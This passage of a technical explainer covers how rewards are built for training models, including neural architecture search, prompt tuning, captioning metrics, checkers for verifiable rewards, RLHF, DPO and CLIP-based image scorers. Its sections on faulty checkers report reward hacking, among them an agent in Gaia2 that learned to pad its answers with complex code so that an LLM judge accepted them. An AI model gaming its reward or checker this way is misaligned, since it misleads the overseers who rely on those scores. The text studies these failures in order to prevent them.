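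Cubing the accuracy gives more weight to differences between good networks. An improvement from 94% to 95% adds 0.027 to the reward, while one from 50% to 51% adds only 0.008.

The controller tried 12,800 architectures, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The search took two weeks, or up to 11,200 GPU-days, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best design had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. Two versions of DenseNet, a network designed by people, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%, so the search matched expert design but did not clearly beat it.

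It did better on language, where the controller designed the repeating cell of a recurrent language model. The reward was 80 divided by the square of the validation perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that follow. The resulting model reached a test perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Zoph and Le also compared the controller with random search on this task, and the controller's best cells were better.

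### What an accuracy reward costs

Scoring an architecture by its validation accuracy means training a network, which can take hours, while a program can score a caption in a fraction of a second. REINFORCE makes this worse because its gradient estimates are noisy, so it has to score many architectures. A later method, ENAS, still uses reinforcement learning but shares one set of weights among all the candidate networks, so none of them has to train from scratch. This reduces the search to about half a GPU-day. The reward then measures how well an architecture works with shared weights, which may not match how well it works after full training.

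Repeated selection also overfits the validation set. Suppose all 12,800 networks have a true accuracy of 95%. On 5,000 images, their measured accuracies would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The highest of 12,800 independent measurements would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about 96.2%. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the inflation, but the highest score is still likely to overstate that network's accuracy. The controller also trains on these scores, so it can learn to favor networks that suit only those 5,000 images.

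An unbiased estimate therefore needs a test set that the search does not use. Zoph and Le computed test performance only once, for the network with the best validation result.

### Differentiable search and what it gives up

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the need for a separate training run per candidate by making the choice of architecture continuous. Each connection in a DARTS network can use one of several operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a plain copy of the input. During the search it computes all of them and adds the results with softmax weights:

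output = Σ_o w_o · o(x), where w_o = exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′)

If the weights are 0.5 for convolution, 0.3 for pooling and 0.2 for copying, the connection outputs a weighted sum of the three results. The numbers α describe the architecture, and a small change in α slightly changes the output, so gradient descent can adjust α.

Ideally, the search would minimise the validation loss L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) stands for the network weights after full training with architecture α. Full training for every α would bring back the original cost, so DARTS approximates it with a single training step:

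w′ = w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α)

It then updates α along the gradient of L_val(w′, α), updates the weights w on the training data, and repeats. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

Liu and colleagues compared the results on CIFAR-10 with those of other methods. They retrained the NASNet-A design in their own setup and reran ENAS with their own selection procedure.

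| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.83% |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning, shared weights) | 4 | 2.91% |
| Random search | 4 | 3.29% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |

DARTS matched NASNet-A's accuracy using a five-hundredth of the compute for its search. Random search came within about half a percentage point of both. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the search space that people designed.

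In exchange, DARTS minimises validation loss instead of maximising accuracy itself. This matters little for classification, where cross-entropy is a good substitute, but it matters more for a goal such as measured running speed, which provides no gradient. All the candidate operations also have to fit in memory together, so Liu and colleagues searched with a small network of 8 cells and then built the final network from 20.

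The search also optimises a blended network rather than the final one. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) added a deliberately bad operation to one search, which replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose it for five of eight connections, and the final network had a test error of 6.95%. Another search had only 81 possible architectures, all measured beforehand. DARTS came close to the best one, but its choices became worse after about 40 epochs, and the blended network's validation error did not reflect this.

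Zela and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the validation set. But the two curves describe different networks, one blended and one discrete, so part of the gap probably comes from discarding operations at the end. Their own measurements support this, since the accuracy lost in that step was large only where the validation loss curved sharply around the solution. Stopping the search when the curvature rose reduced the error in the noise experiment to 4.17%. Stopping on validation error would not have worked, because the search optimises validation performance directly, so it keeps improving.

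### Prompts that raise classification accuracy

Classification results can also serve as the reward for a policy that writes prompts. In *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the policy is a frozen language model with a small trainable layer inside it. It writes a prompt of two or five tokens, which a second frozen model, RoBERTa-large, uses to classify texts. To classify a film review, for example, RoBERTa fills in a blank after the review and the prompt, and the words "great" and "terrible" stand for the two classes.

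Raw accuracy would be a coarse reward here, because there are only 16 labelled examples per class. Deng and colleagues instead used the gap between the probability of the right label and the highest probability of any wrong one:

Gap = P(right label) − max P(wrong label)

If "great" is the right label and has probability 0.6, while "terrible" has 0.4, the gap is 0.2. The gap is positive exactly when the classification is correct, and the reward then multiplies it by a large number. This extra weight on correct answers guards against a known exploit, in which a policy rewarded only for the probability of the right label may find prompts that push almost every text into one class.

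Some texts are easier to classify than others, so the method normalises each text's rewards across prompts, much as GRPO later did for groups of answers. It trains with soft Q-learning, which is related to value learning and often did better than policy gradients in preliminary experiments.

Across seven datasets, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 69.5% for fine-tuning all of RoBERTa on the same few examples. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 82.8% with the handwritten prompt to 92.5%. Fine-tuning was better on news topics, with 84.9% accuracy compared with 80.2% for the five-token prompts.

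Many of the learned prompts are gibberish. One, from a related experiment on rewriting sentences with a different sentiment, reads "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The reward has no term for readability, so training doesn't push the policy toward readable prompts. When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent text, performance on the rewriting task dropped sharply. The gibberish prompts also often worked on language models other than the one used in training.

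### Captioning metrics

Rennie and colleagues' self-critical sequence training uses CIDEr as the reward and the greedy caption's score as the baseline. CIDEr compares a caption's word sequences with those of human captions, giving less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset. The policy first learns to imitate human captions with cross-entropy, then trains on CIDEr.

Rennie and colleagues also trained the same captioner on three metrics besides CIDEr, which also compare a caption with human-written ones. The table's first row gives the scores after imitation alone, and the other rows give the change from those scores.

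| Training objective | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rises most in the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raises the other three, which makes it a fairly safe choice. Training on METEOR raises METEOR slightly but lowers the other three, CIDEr most of all, so someone who checked only METEOR would think the training had succeeded.

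Models can game CIDEr, even the version that Rennie and colleagues used, which included defences such as a penalty based on sentence length. When the reward left out the end-of-sentence token, trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. Counting the token as a word fixed this, because an incomplete sentence then loses a large part of its score.

CIDEr's main drawback is that it needs human captions. The training set has five for each of its 113,287 images, or more than half a million in total. CLIPScore can be used when no such captions exist, and clinical accuracy metrics can replace CIDEr when the text is a medical report.

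### Detection and segmentation

In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) applied REINFORCE to tasks whose output is not text. Their models first learn to imitate human annotations and then train on a reward, using the score of a second sample for the same image as the baseline. They thought reinforcement learning from scratch was most likely infeasible, because a random output would almost never earn a reward.

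An object detector must draw a box around each object and name it. Their detector writes its boxes as a sequence of tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 1,000 values, so it can sample boxes the way a language model samples words. Detection metrics compare boxes by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 10 × 10 pixels lies two pixels to the right of a true box of the same size, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, for an IoU of 0.67. The prediction counts as a match if its IoU exceeds a threshold.

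The standard metrics describe a whole dataset, but REINFORCE needs a reward for each image. As Jaeger and Geiger note, the usual solution is a per-image reward that correlates strongly with the metric. To improve recall, the share of objects found, Pinto and colleagues used

reward = matched objects − 0.3 × duplicate boxes

An image in which the detector finds eight objects and draws two boxes twice scores 8 − 0.6 = 7.4.

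Mean average precision (mAP) is harder to split into a reward for each image because it ranks boxes from all the images by the detector's confidence. They instead averaged the recall reward over several IoU thresholds, weighted the classes by frequency, and taught the detector its confidence values with an ordinary supervised loss. For panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background region, the reward is the sum of the IoUs of matched regions minus 0.3 for each unmatched prediction. The usual metric, panoptic quality (PQ), also penalises missed regions.

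| Metric on the COCO images | After imitation | After reward tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, up to 100 boxes per image | 54.4% | 68.4% |
| mAP | 39.2% | 54.3% |
| PQ | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| CIDEr, smaller captioner | 120.0 | 134.5 |

An earlier detector of the same size, Pix2seq, reached 47.1% mAP using several hand-designed tricks. The large gain in mAP combines the effects of the reward and the newly learned confidence values, so the recall result is cleaner evidence for reward tuning. The PQ gain is modest, but it takes a model using 512-pixel images slightly past the 45.8% of a version using 1,280-pixel images.

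The reward and the metric are different formulas, so one could rise without the other. Pinto and colleagues tracked both during training and saw no significant divergence.

They also examined how tuning changes a captioner's outputs. The imitation model could already write captions with very high CIDEr scores, but fewer than 5% of its samples were expected to score above 125, compared with more than half after tuning. Choosing the most probable of 10,000 samples from the imitation model still gave much worse captions than the tuned model, so the imitation model's probabilities did not identify its best captions. Much of the reward's benefit therefore comes from making good captions more likely, and less from producing captions that the model could not write before.

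Where good samples already exist, best-of-n filtering can achieve some of what reinforcement learning does. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, scoring samples with simple measurements of the text. Vocabulary diversity rose by up to 43% and toxicity fell by up to 40%. Answer length rose by up to 116%, which is an improvement only if the user wants longer answers.

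Pinto and colleagues trained a model to colour black-and-white photographs using a reward that required no reference answer. The reward was the share of vivid pixels multiplied by a measure of the variety of hues. In 1,000 steps, the share of vivid pixels rose from 46% to 97%. The formula does not measure whether a colour suits the object, so it would reward a green sky as much as a blue one.

Later work uses similar rewards for models that take both images and text as input. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) rewards bounding boxes by IoU with a threshold of 0.5, and lists of categories by their overlap with the correct list. The OCR reward for image generators, described earlier, works the same way.

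### Rewards checked by programs

Mathematics and code became the most important uses of task rewards in 2025 and 2026. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks and scores each answer a language model gives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving recent progress in reasoning models.

The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a simple sum:

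reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the correct one. For code, a program runs the solution. The format reward checks that the model followed the required layout, which also helps the checker find the answer. No part of the reward grades the reasoning, so the model can find its own way to solve the problem.

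DeepSeek trained its earlier mathematics model on scores from a reward model. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, it used rules instead of neural reward models, because it had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. The first version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to GRPO on these rules, without demonstrations. Its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, which the rules did not penalise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the full R1 model alternates between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Its training adds a rule for consistent language and uses reward models only in the last stage, to score helpfulness and safety, which no program can check.

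### When the checker is incomplete

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still accept wrong answers if the rule is incomplete. For example, if the tests for a sorting function try only three lists, code that stores the three expected results passes without sorting anything. A checker can also reject correct answers. One that compares text may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2, and training then makes a correct answer less likely.

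*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies wrong answers that a fixed checker accepts and derives the conditions under which training raises the reward while correctness falls. A small example gives the mechanism. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 60% are errors that the checker accepts, and 35% are errors that it rejects. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, so the average reward is 0.65. As with the three captions earlier, the gradient for each logit is the probability of that kind of answer times the difference between its reward and the average:

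- correct answers: 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175
- accepted errors: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21
- rejected errors: 0.35 × (−0.65) = −0.2275

After one step of size 1, the average reward is 0.74, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 5.0% to 4.8%. Correct answers earn the full reward, but the errors that the checker accepts are twelve times as common, so their logit rises twelve times as fast. If the model had started with 30% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, the same step would have raised the correct share to 36%. How much damage a faulty checker does therefore depends on how often the model already makes the errors that the checker misses.

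This helps explain a disagreement that *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes. Some researchers argue that training can tolerate a noisy checker, while others find that the overall error rate does not predict the effects of systematic errors. Both can be right, because random mistakes partly average out over many samples, but a policy can learn to produce an error that the checker always accepts.

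The paper's experiments support the concern about systematic errors. It turns written policies into executable rules that check both a decision and the reasons for it, which gives an exact reward for comparison. It also defines seven faulty checkers, each with a defect in one stage of the scoring. Training on one lenient checker produced a lower exact reward than training on the exact reward itself in every replication, and the difference was significant in most of them. A second lenient checker, with a different structure, lowered the exact reward even more.

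Realistic bugs can cause the same problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines faulty checkers for mathematics, code, and the structured commands that models use to call other software. Search and a simple form of reinforcement learning both found answers with high reward and low correctness. These were controlled tests rather than full training runs of a language model, so they show that the bugs can be exploited, but not how often a large model would find them.

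*Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent found such an exploit during training. The checker combines fixed rules with a language model that judges the parts rules cannot compare exactly. In search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which caused the judge to wrongly accept them. An added check on answer style stopped this. The exploit worked on the pretrained judge, so it is weaker evidence about checkers that use only rules.

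A developer can look for these faults before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends feeding the checker many unusual answers, comparing strict and permissive versions of it, and inspecting the answers on which they disagree. *Gaia2* tested its checker by altering correct solutions in ways known to preserve or destroy correctness, then seeing whether the verdict changed accordingly. Such tests take little computation compared with a training run, and they find errors before the policy learns to exploit them.

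## How are human preferences turned into a reward?

A program can check a sum or run a test suite, but no rule defines a good summary or an attractive picture. People can recognise one, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and tune the policy on the reward model's scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began with simulated robots and Atari games and later became a standard way to train language models.

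### Why people do not score every sample

Policy-gradient training needs a score for every output it samples, and it needs new samples after each round of updates. People are too slow to provide all these scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries, which took thousands of hours of labelling, or at least about two minutes per comparison. At two minutes each, judging a million samples for a training run would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Training would also have to stop after every batch until the scores arrived.

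A reward model scores an output in a fraction of a second, but people have judged almost none of the outputs it scores. The policy therefore learns from predictions of how people would judge them.

### Collecting comparisons

Researchers usually ask people which of two outputs is better instead of asking them to score each one. Two people may give the same summary different scores, such as 7 and 5 out of 10, but still agree on whether they prefer it to another summary.

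Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the post's own writer, and asked labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Because people disagree about many pairs, even a very good reward model will seem wrong on many of them.

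*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general requests, most of them from users of OpenAI's models, to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is faster than judging pairs one at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With 33,000 training prompts, this makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs if there are no ties.

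Pairs from the same ranking share answers, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model already trained on demonstrations of the task. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs one number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y.

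The data contain choices and no scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If y_w is the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one, the loss for the pair is

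loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is 0.37. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient is more than twice as large and pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

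Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to every answer's score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another does not mean that the first answer is better. This is a good reason to use a per-prompt baseline, such as the group mean in GRPO, which removes any constant the reward model has added for that prompt.

The resulting reward models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On news articles, which were not in the training data, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate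 for the group left out, so they had mostly learned preferences that labellers share.

But an average can hide a consistent error. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and a policy can exploit a consistent bias much more easily than random noise.

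### Maximising reward minus a KL penalty

The last step tunes the policy on the frozen reward model's scores, usually with PPO in this early work. The objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy samples. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. In practice, training subtracts the penalty from each answer's reward:

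R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

If an answer is eight times as likely as under the starting model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.08, so with β = 0.1 its reward falls by 0.21.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from always producing the same kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

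The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given change. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies the formula to the three captions from the REINFORCE example, whose rewards are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50.

| β | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 | Average reward | KL from the start |
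|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.640 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.653 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.756 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.800 | 1.20 |

With β = 1 the policy hardly changes, and with β = 0.01 it writes only caption 2. Writing only caption 2 is right if it really is the best caption, but if the reward model's score of 0.80 is wrong, the smallest β does the most harm. The suitable β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

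The penalty does not protect abilities that the reward model does not measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT became worse at some standard language tasks, including translation from French. They reduced this decline by mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text.

### What RLHF achieved

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a post to the one the post's author wrote. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after RLHF, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43%. Part of RLHF's advantage came from longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the RLHF models by about 5 percentage points, but people still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Tuning that model took about 320 GPU-days.

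In InstructGPT's best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. But GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so these results combine the effects of demonstrations and RLHF. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations, which is a better estimate of what the human comparisons added.

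Labellers who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues still describe the result as alignment with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

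r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

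This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the reward. Minimising it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect on pairs the policy currently orders wrongly. Both answers come from a fixed dataset, so training needs no sampling and ordinary backpropagation works.

At the start, the policy equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 0.5. To reach the 0.69 of the earlier example with β = 0.1, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. Spread over 100 tokens, this is a relative gain of only about 8% per token.

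*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as removing "explicit" reward modelling. An implicit reward remains in the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the starting model's, so DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on the quality of the comparisons.

On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues later found that PPO did worse than simple REINFORCE variants on summarisation, so DPO's lead may be partly due to PPO being a weak baseline. DPO's clearer advantage is that it is much easier to run.

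DPO still needs comparisons from the domain where the policy will be used. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise radiology reports but has only the Reddit comparisons. With a reward model trained on these, the hospital can sample radiology summaries, score them, and have doctors check some of the scores. The scores may be poor, but they depend on what the policy writes about radiology. DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset, so the policy gets no feedback on radiology summaries, and its behaviour on them depends on what carries over from Reddit.

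Models tuned on preferences about Reddit summaries can keep some of their performance on other text. When Rafailov and colleagues applied such models to news articles, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. Both figures are far below those on Reddit, though the human-written news summaries may be harder to beat. Rafailov and colleagues treat this as initial evidence and leave open how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

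The answers in the dataset should also resemble what the starting model would write. When the model that wrote the answers was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first trained their starting model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch.

### Image scorers built on CLIP

Reward models for images use the same kinds of human data, but most start from CLIP. The simplest design leaves CLIP unchanged and fits a linear function to its image vectors. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, fitted such a function to 15,000 comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The function was meant for comparing settings cheaply before paying for human evaluation.

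The *LAION aesthetic predictor* uses ratings instead of comparisons. LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets, and it built the predictor to select attractive images for training. The score is

score = w · v + b

where v is CLIP's vector for the image, and w and b come from fitting human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Some descriptions call the predictor a multi-layer network. The code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* explains why: it stacks several linear layers, but the nonlinear functions between them are switched off, so the whole stack is equivalent to one linear function. The prompt does not appear in the formula, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing still scores well.

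The predictor's training data includes more than the 176,000 ratings usually cited. According to LAION, those ratings are for AI-generated images, and the improved version also trained on about 250,000 photographs and a set of logos. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) counts 428,632 training images in total. About 60% are photographs from an English-language competition website, where members voted on how well a photograph suited a theme. Fifty people supplied 87% of the ratings for the AI-generated images, and 18 volunteers rated the logos.

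The predictor's scores reflect these origins. Taylor and colleagues applied it to 81,444 works of art, mostly modern Western paintings, using the common threshold of 6.5 for a high-quality image. The works that passed included 208 of the 214 by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, but only one of the 762 by Picasso. This difference is more a matter of taste than an error, but a policy trained on the score will learn the same taste.

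PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) take the prompt into account by fine-tuning both of CLIP's networks on human choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, made a web application in which people typed a prompt, received two images and chose one. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. PickScore is CLIP's similarity between prompt and image, multiplied by a learned scale T:

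s(x, y) = T × (text vector of x · image vector of y)

Training passes the two images' scores through a softmax, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two images for the same prompt score 21.5 and 23.4, the predicted probability that a user prefers the second is σ(1.9) = 0.87. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The first *Human Preference Score* (2023) retrained only the last layers of a smaller CLIP network. Its successor, *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), collected 798,090 choices from 57 paid annotators, who compared images from nine generators and a set of real photographs. ChatGPT rewrote many of the prompts to remove style words such as artists' names, which can contradict each other and confuse annotators.

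*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from BLIP, another network pretrained on images and text, instead of CLIP, and uses 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators. CLIP compresses the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end, whereas ImageReward combines BLIP's image and text features through cross-attention, which relates individual words to parts of the image. A small network then produces the score. With the same training data, the BLIP version reached 65.1% accuracy and a version built on CLIP reached 63.0%. The BLIP version trained on 1,000 prompts also did slightly better than the CLIP version trained on 8,000.

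The table shows how often each scorer agreed with human choices on three test sets, using measurements from Kirstain et al. and Wu et al.

| Scorer | Starting network | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPSv2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | CLIP | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| LAION predictor | CLIP | 56.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| HPS | CLIP | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
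| HPSv2 | CLIP | not tested | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| Another person | | 68.0% | 65.3% | 78.1% |

Random guessing scores 56.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test, which gives partial credit for ties, and 50% on the other two. PickScore scored higher than the people it was compared with, a result Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. Those people were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the original user had in mind. Wu and colleagues chose HPSv2's training settings by its accuracy on the HPSv2 test set, so its score of 83.3% is probably somewhat too high.

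The HPSv2 test is also easier than scoring images during reinforcement learning. The LAION predictor gets 76.8% right without using the prompt, so many of the pairs must be decidable on looks alone. Annotators agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor. GRPO compares images that one policy made for the same prompt, which are usually even closer in quality. Accuracy on such close pairs matters more for training and is likely to be much lower than 83%.

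### Several scorers, one representation

PickScore, HPSv2, the LAION predictor and CLIPScore all depend on what CLIP learned from captions on the web, although each except CLIPScore also uses its own human data. The LAION predictor is strictly limited by CLIP's image vectors, because the difference between two images' scores is w · (v₁ − v₂). If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to a normal hand and a hand with six fingers, their scores will be nearly the same too, whatever the human ratings were. Fine-tuning can change the vectors, so PickScore and HPSv2 can in principle learn differences that CLIP misses, but only if the human choices depend on those differences often enough.

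Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether scorers detect malformed objects. They made 202 pairs of images, each with one well-formed image and one with a visible fault, and measured how often a scorer rated the well-formed image higher, counting a tie as half. HPS achieved 0.53, no better than chance, and the LAION predictor achieved 0.42, so it rated the faulty image higher more often than the well-formed one. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, achieved 0.68.

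A weakness inherited from CLIP would produce this pattern, but CLIP cannot be the whole explanation. A reward from an object detector that does not use CLIP scored only 0.58, mostly because it gave both images the same score. Hong and colleagues call insensitivity to local structure a "systematic blind spot" of current reward designs in general.

Four CLIP-based scores that rise together are weaker evidence of better images than four independent measurements would be. Adding several of these scores into one reward may also reinforce a shared error instead of averaging it out. A scorer with a different backbone, or a small panel of people, is a better check.

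### Reward models built on vision-language models

Text reward models have been language models since Stiennon and colleagues' work. Image scorers moved to large models later, and by 2025 and 2026 many new ones used a vision-language model, which can answer detailed questions about a picture. Hong and colleagues describe three ways to get a score from such a model: asking it to write a number, adding a layer that outputs one, or asking a question such as "Does this image match the prompt?" and using the probability of "yes".

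Whether a scorer writes out its score or computes it from token probabilities affects training. UnifiedReward, which writes its scores, was right on 86 of Hong and colleagues' pairs, wrong on 24 and tied on 92. It was therefore right on 78% of the pairs it didn't tie, compared with 68% for ImageReward, but frequent ties leave GRPO with less to learn from. Hong and colleagues' own scorer uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and it tied on only two pairs. Its accuracy was 80%, though its instructions had been tuned on about 200 labelled images to detect this kind of fault.

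Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, took the second approach and returned to the LAION predictor's simple design. They fitted a linear function to the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL, a frozen vision-language model from Alibaba. Their training pairs contain no human preferences. Each consists of a real caption and a copy with a small error, such as calling a red fence blue.

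They tested the linear scorer on three benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it beat GPT-4o by 6.6 percentage points on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on Multimodal RewardBench and MMRB2. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it is a modest standard by late 2026. Absolute accuracy could also improve a lot. Averaged over MMRB2's four tasks, the linear scorer reached 59.9%, and Qwen3-VL reached 64.6% when it wrote out a judgement. Written judgements take more computation because the model generates text for each pair in both orders, while the linear scorer processes each answer once.

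A reward model with a higher benchmark score is not necessarily more useful. Li and colleagues trained two scorers on different halves of their caption errors. These had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in how well they detected made-up details. When Li and colleagues used their scorers to pick the best of 16 answers, the benchmark ranking did not predict which scorer would pick best. Retraining one scorer on mistakes from the model whose captions it judged lowered its benchmark accuracy, but the captions it selected mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture. Before using a reward model for training, it is worth testing it on pairs of outputs from the policy it will score.

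## How is CLIP similarity used as a reward, and how well does it work?

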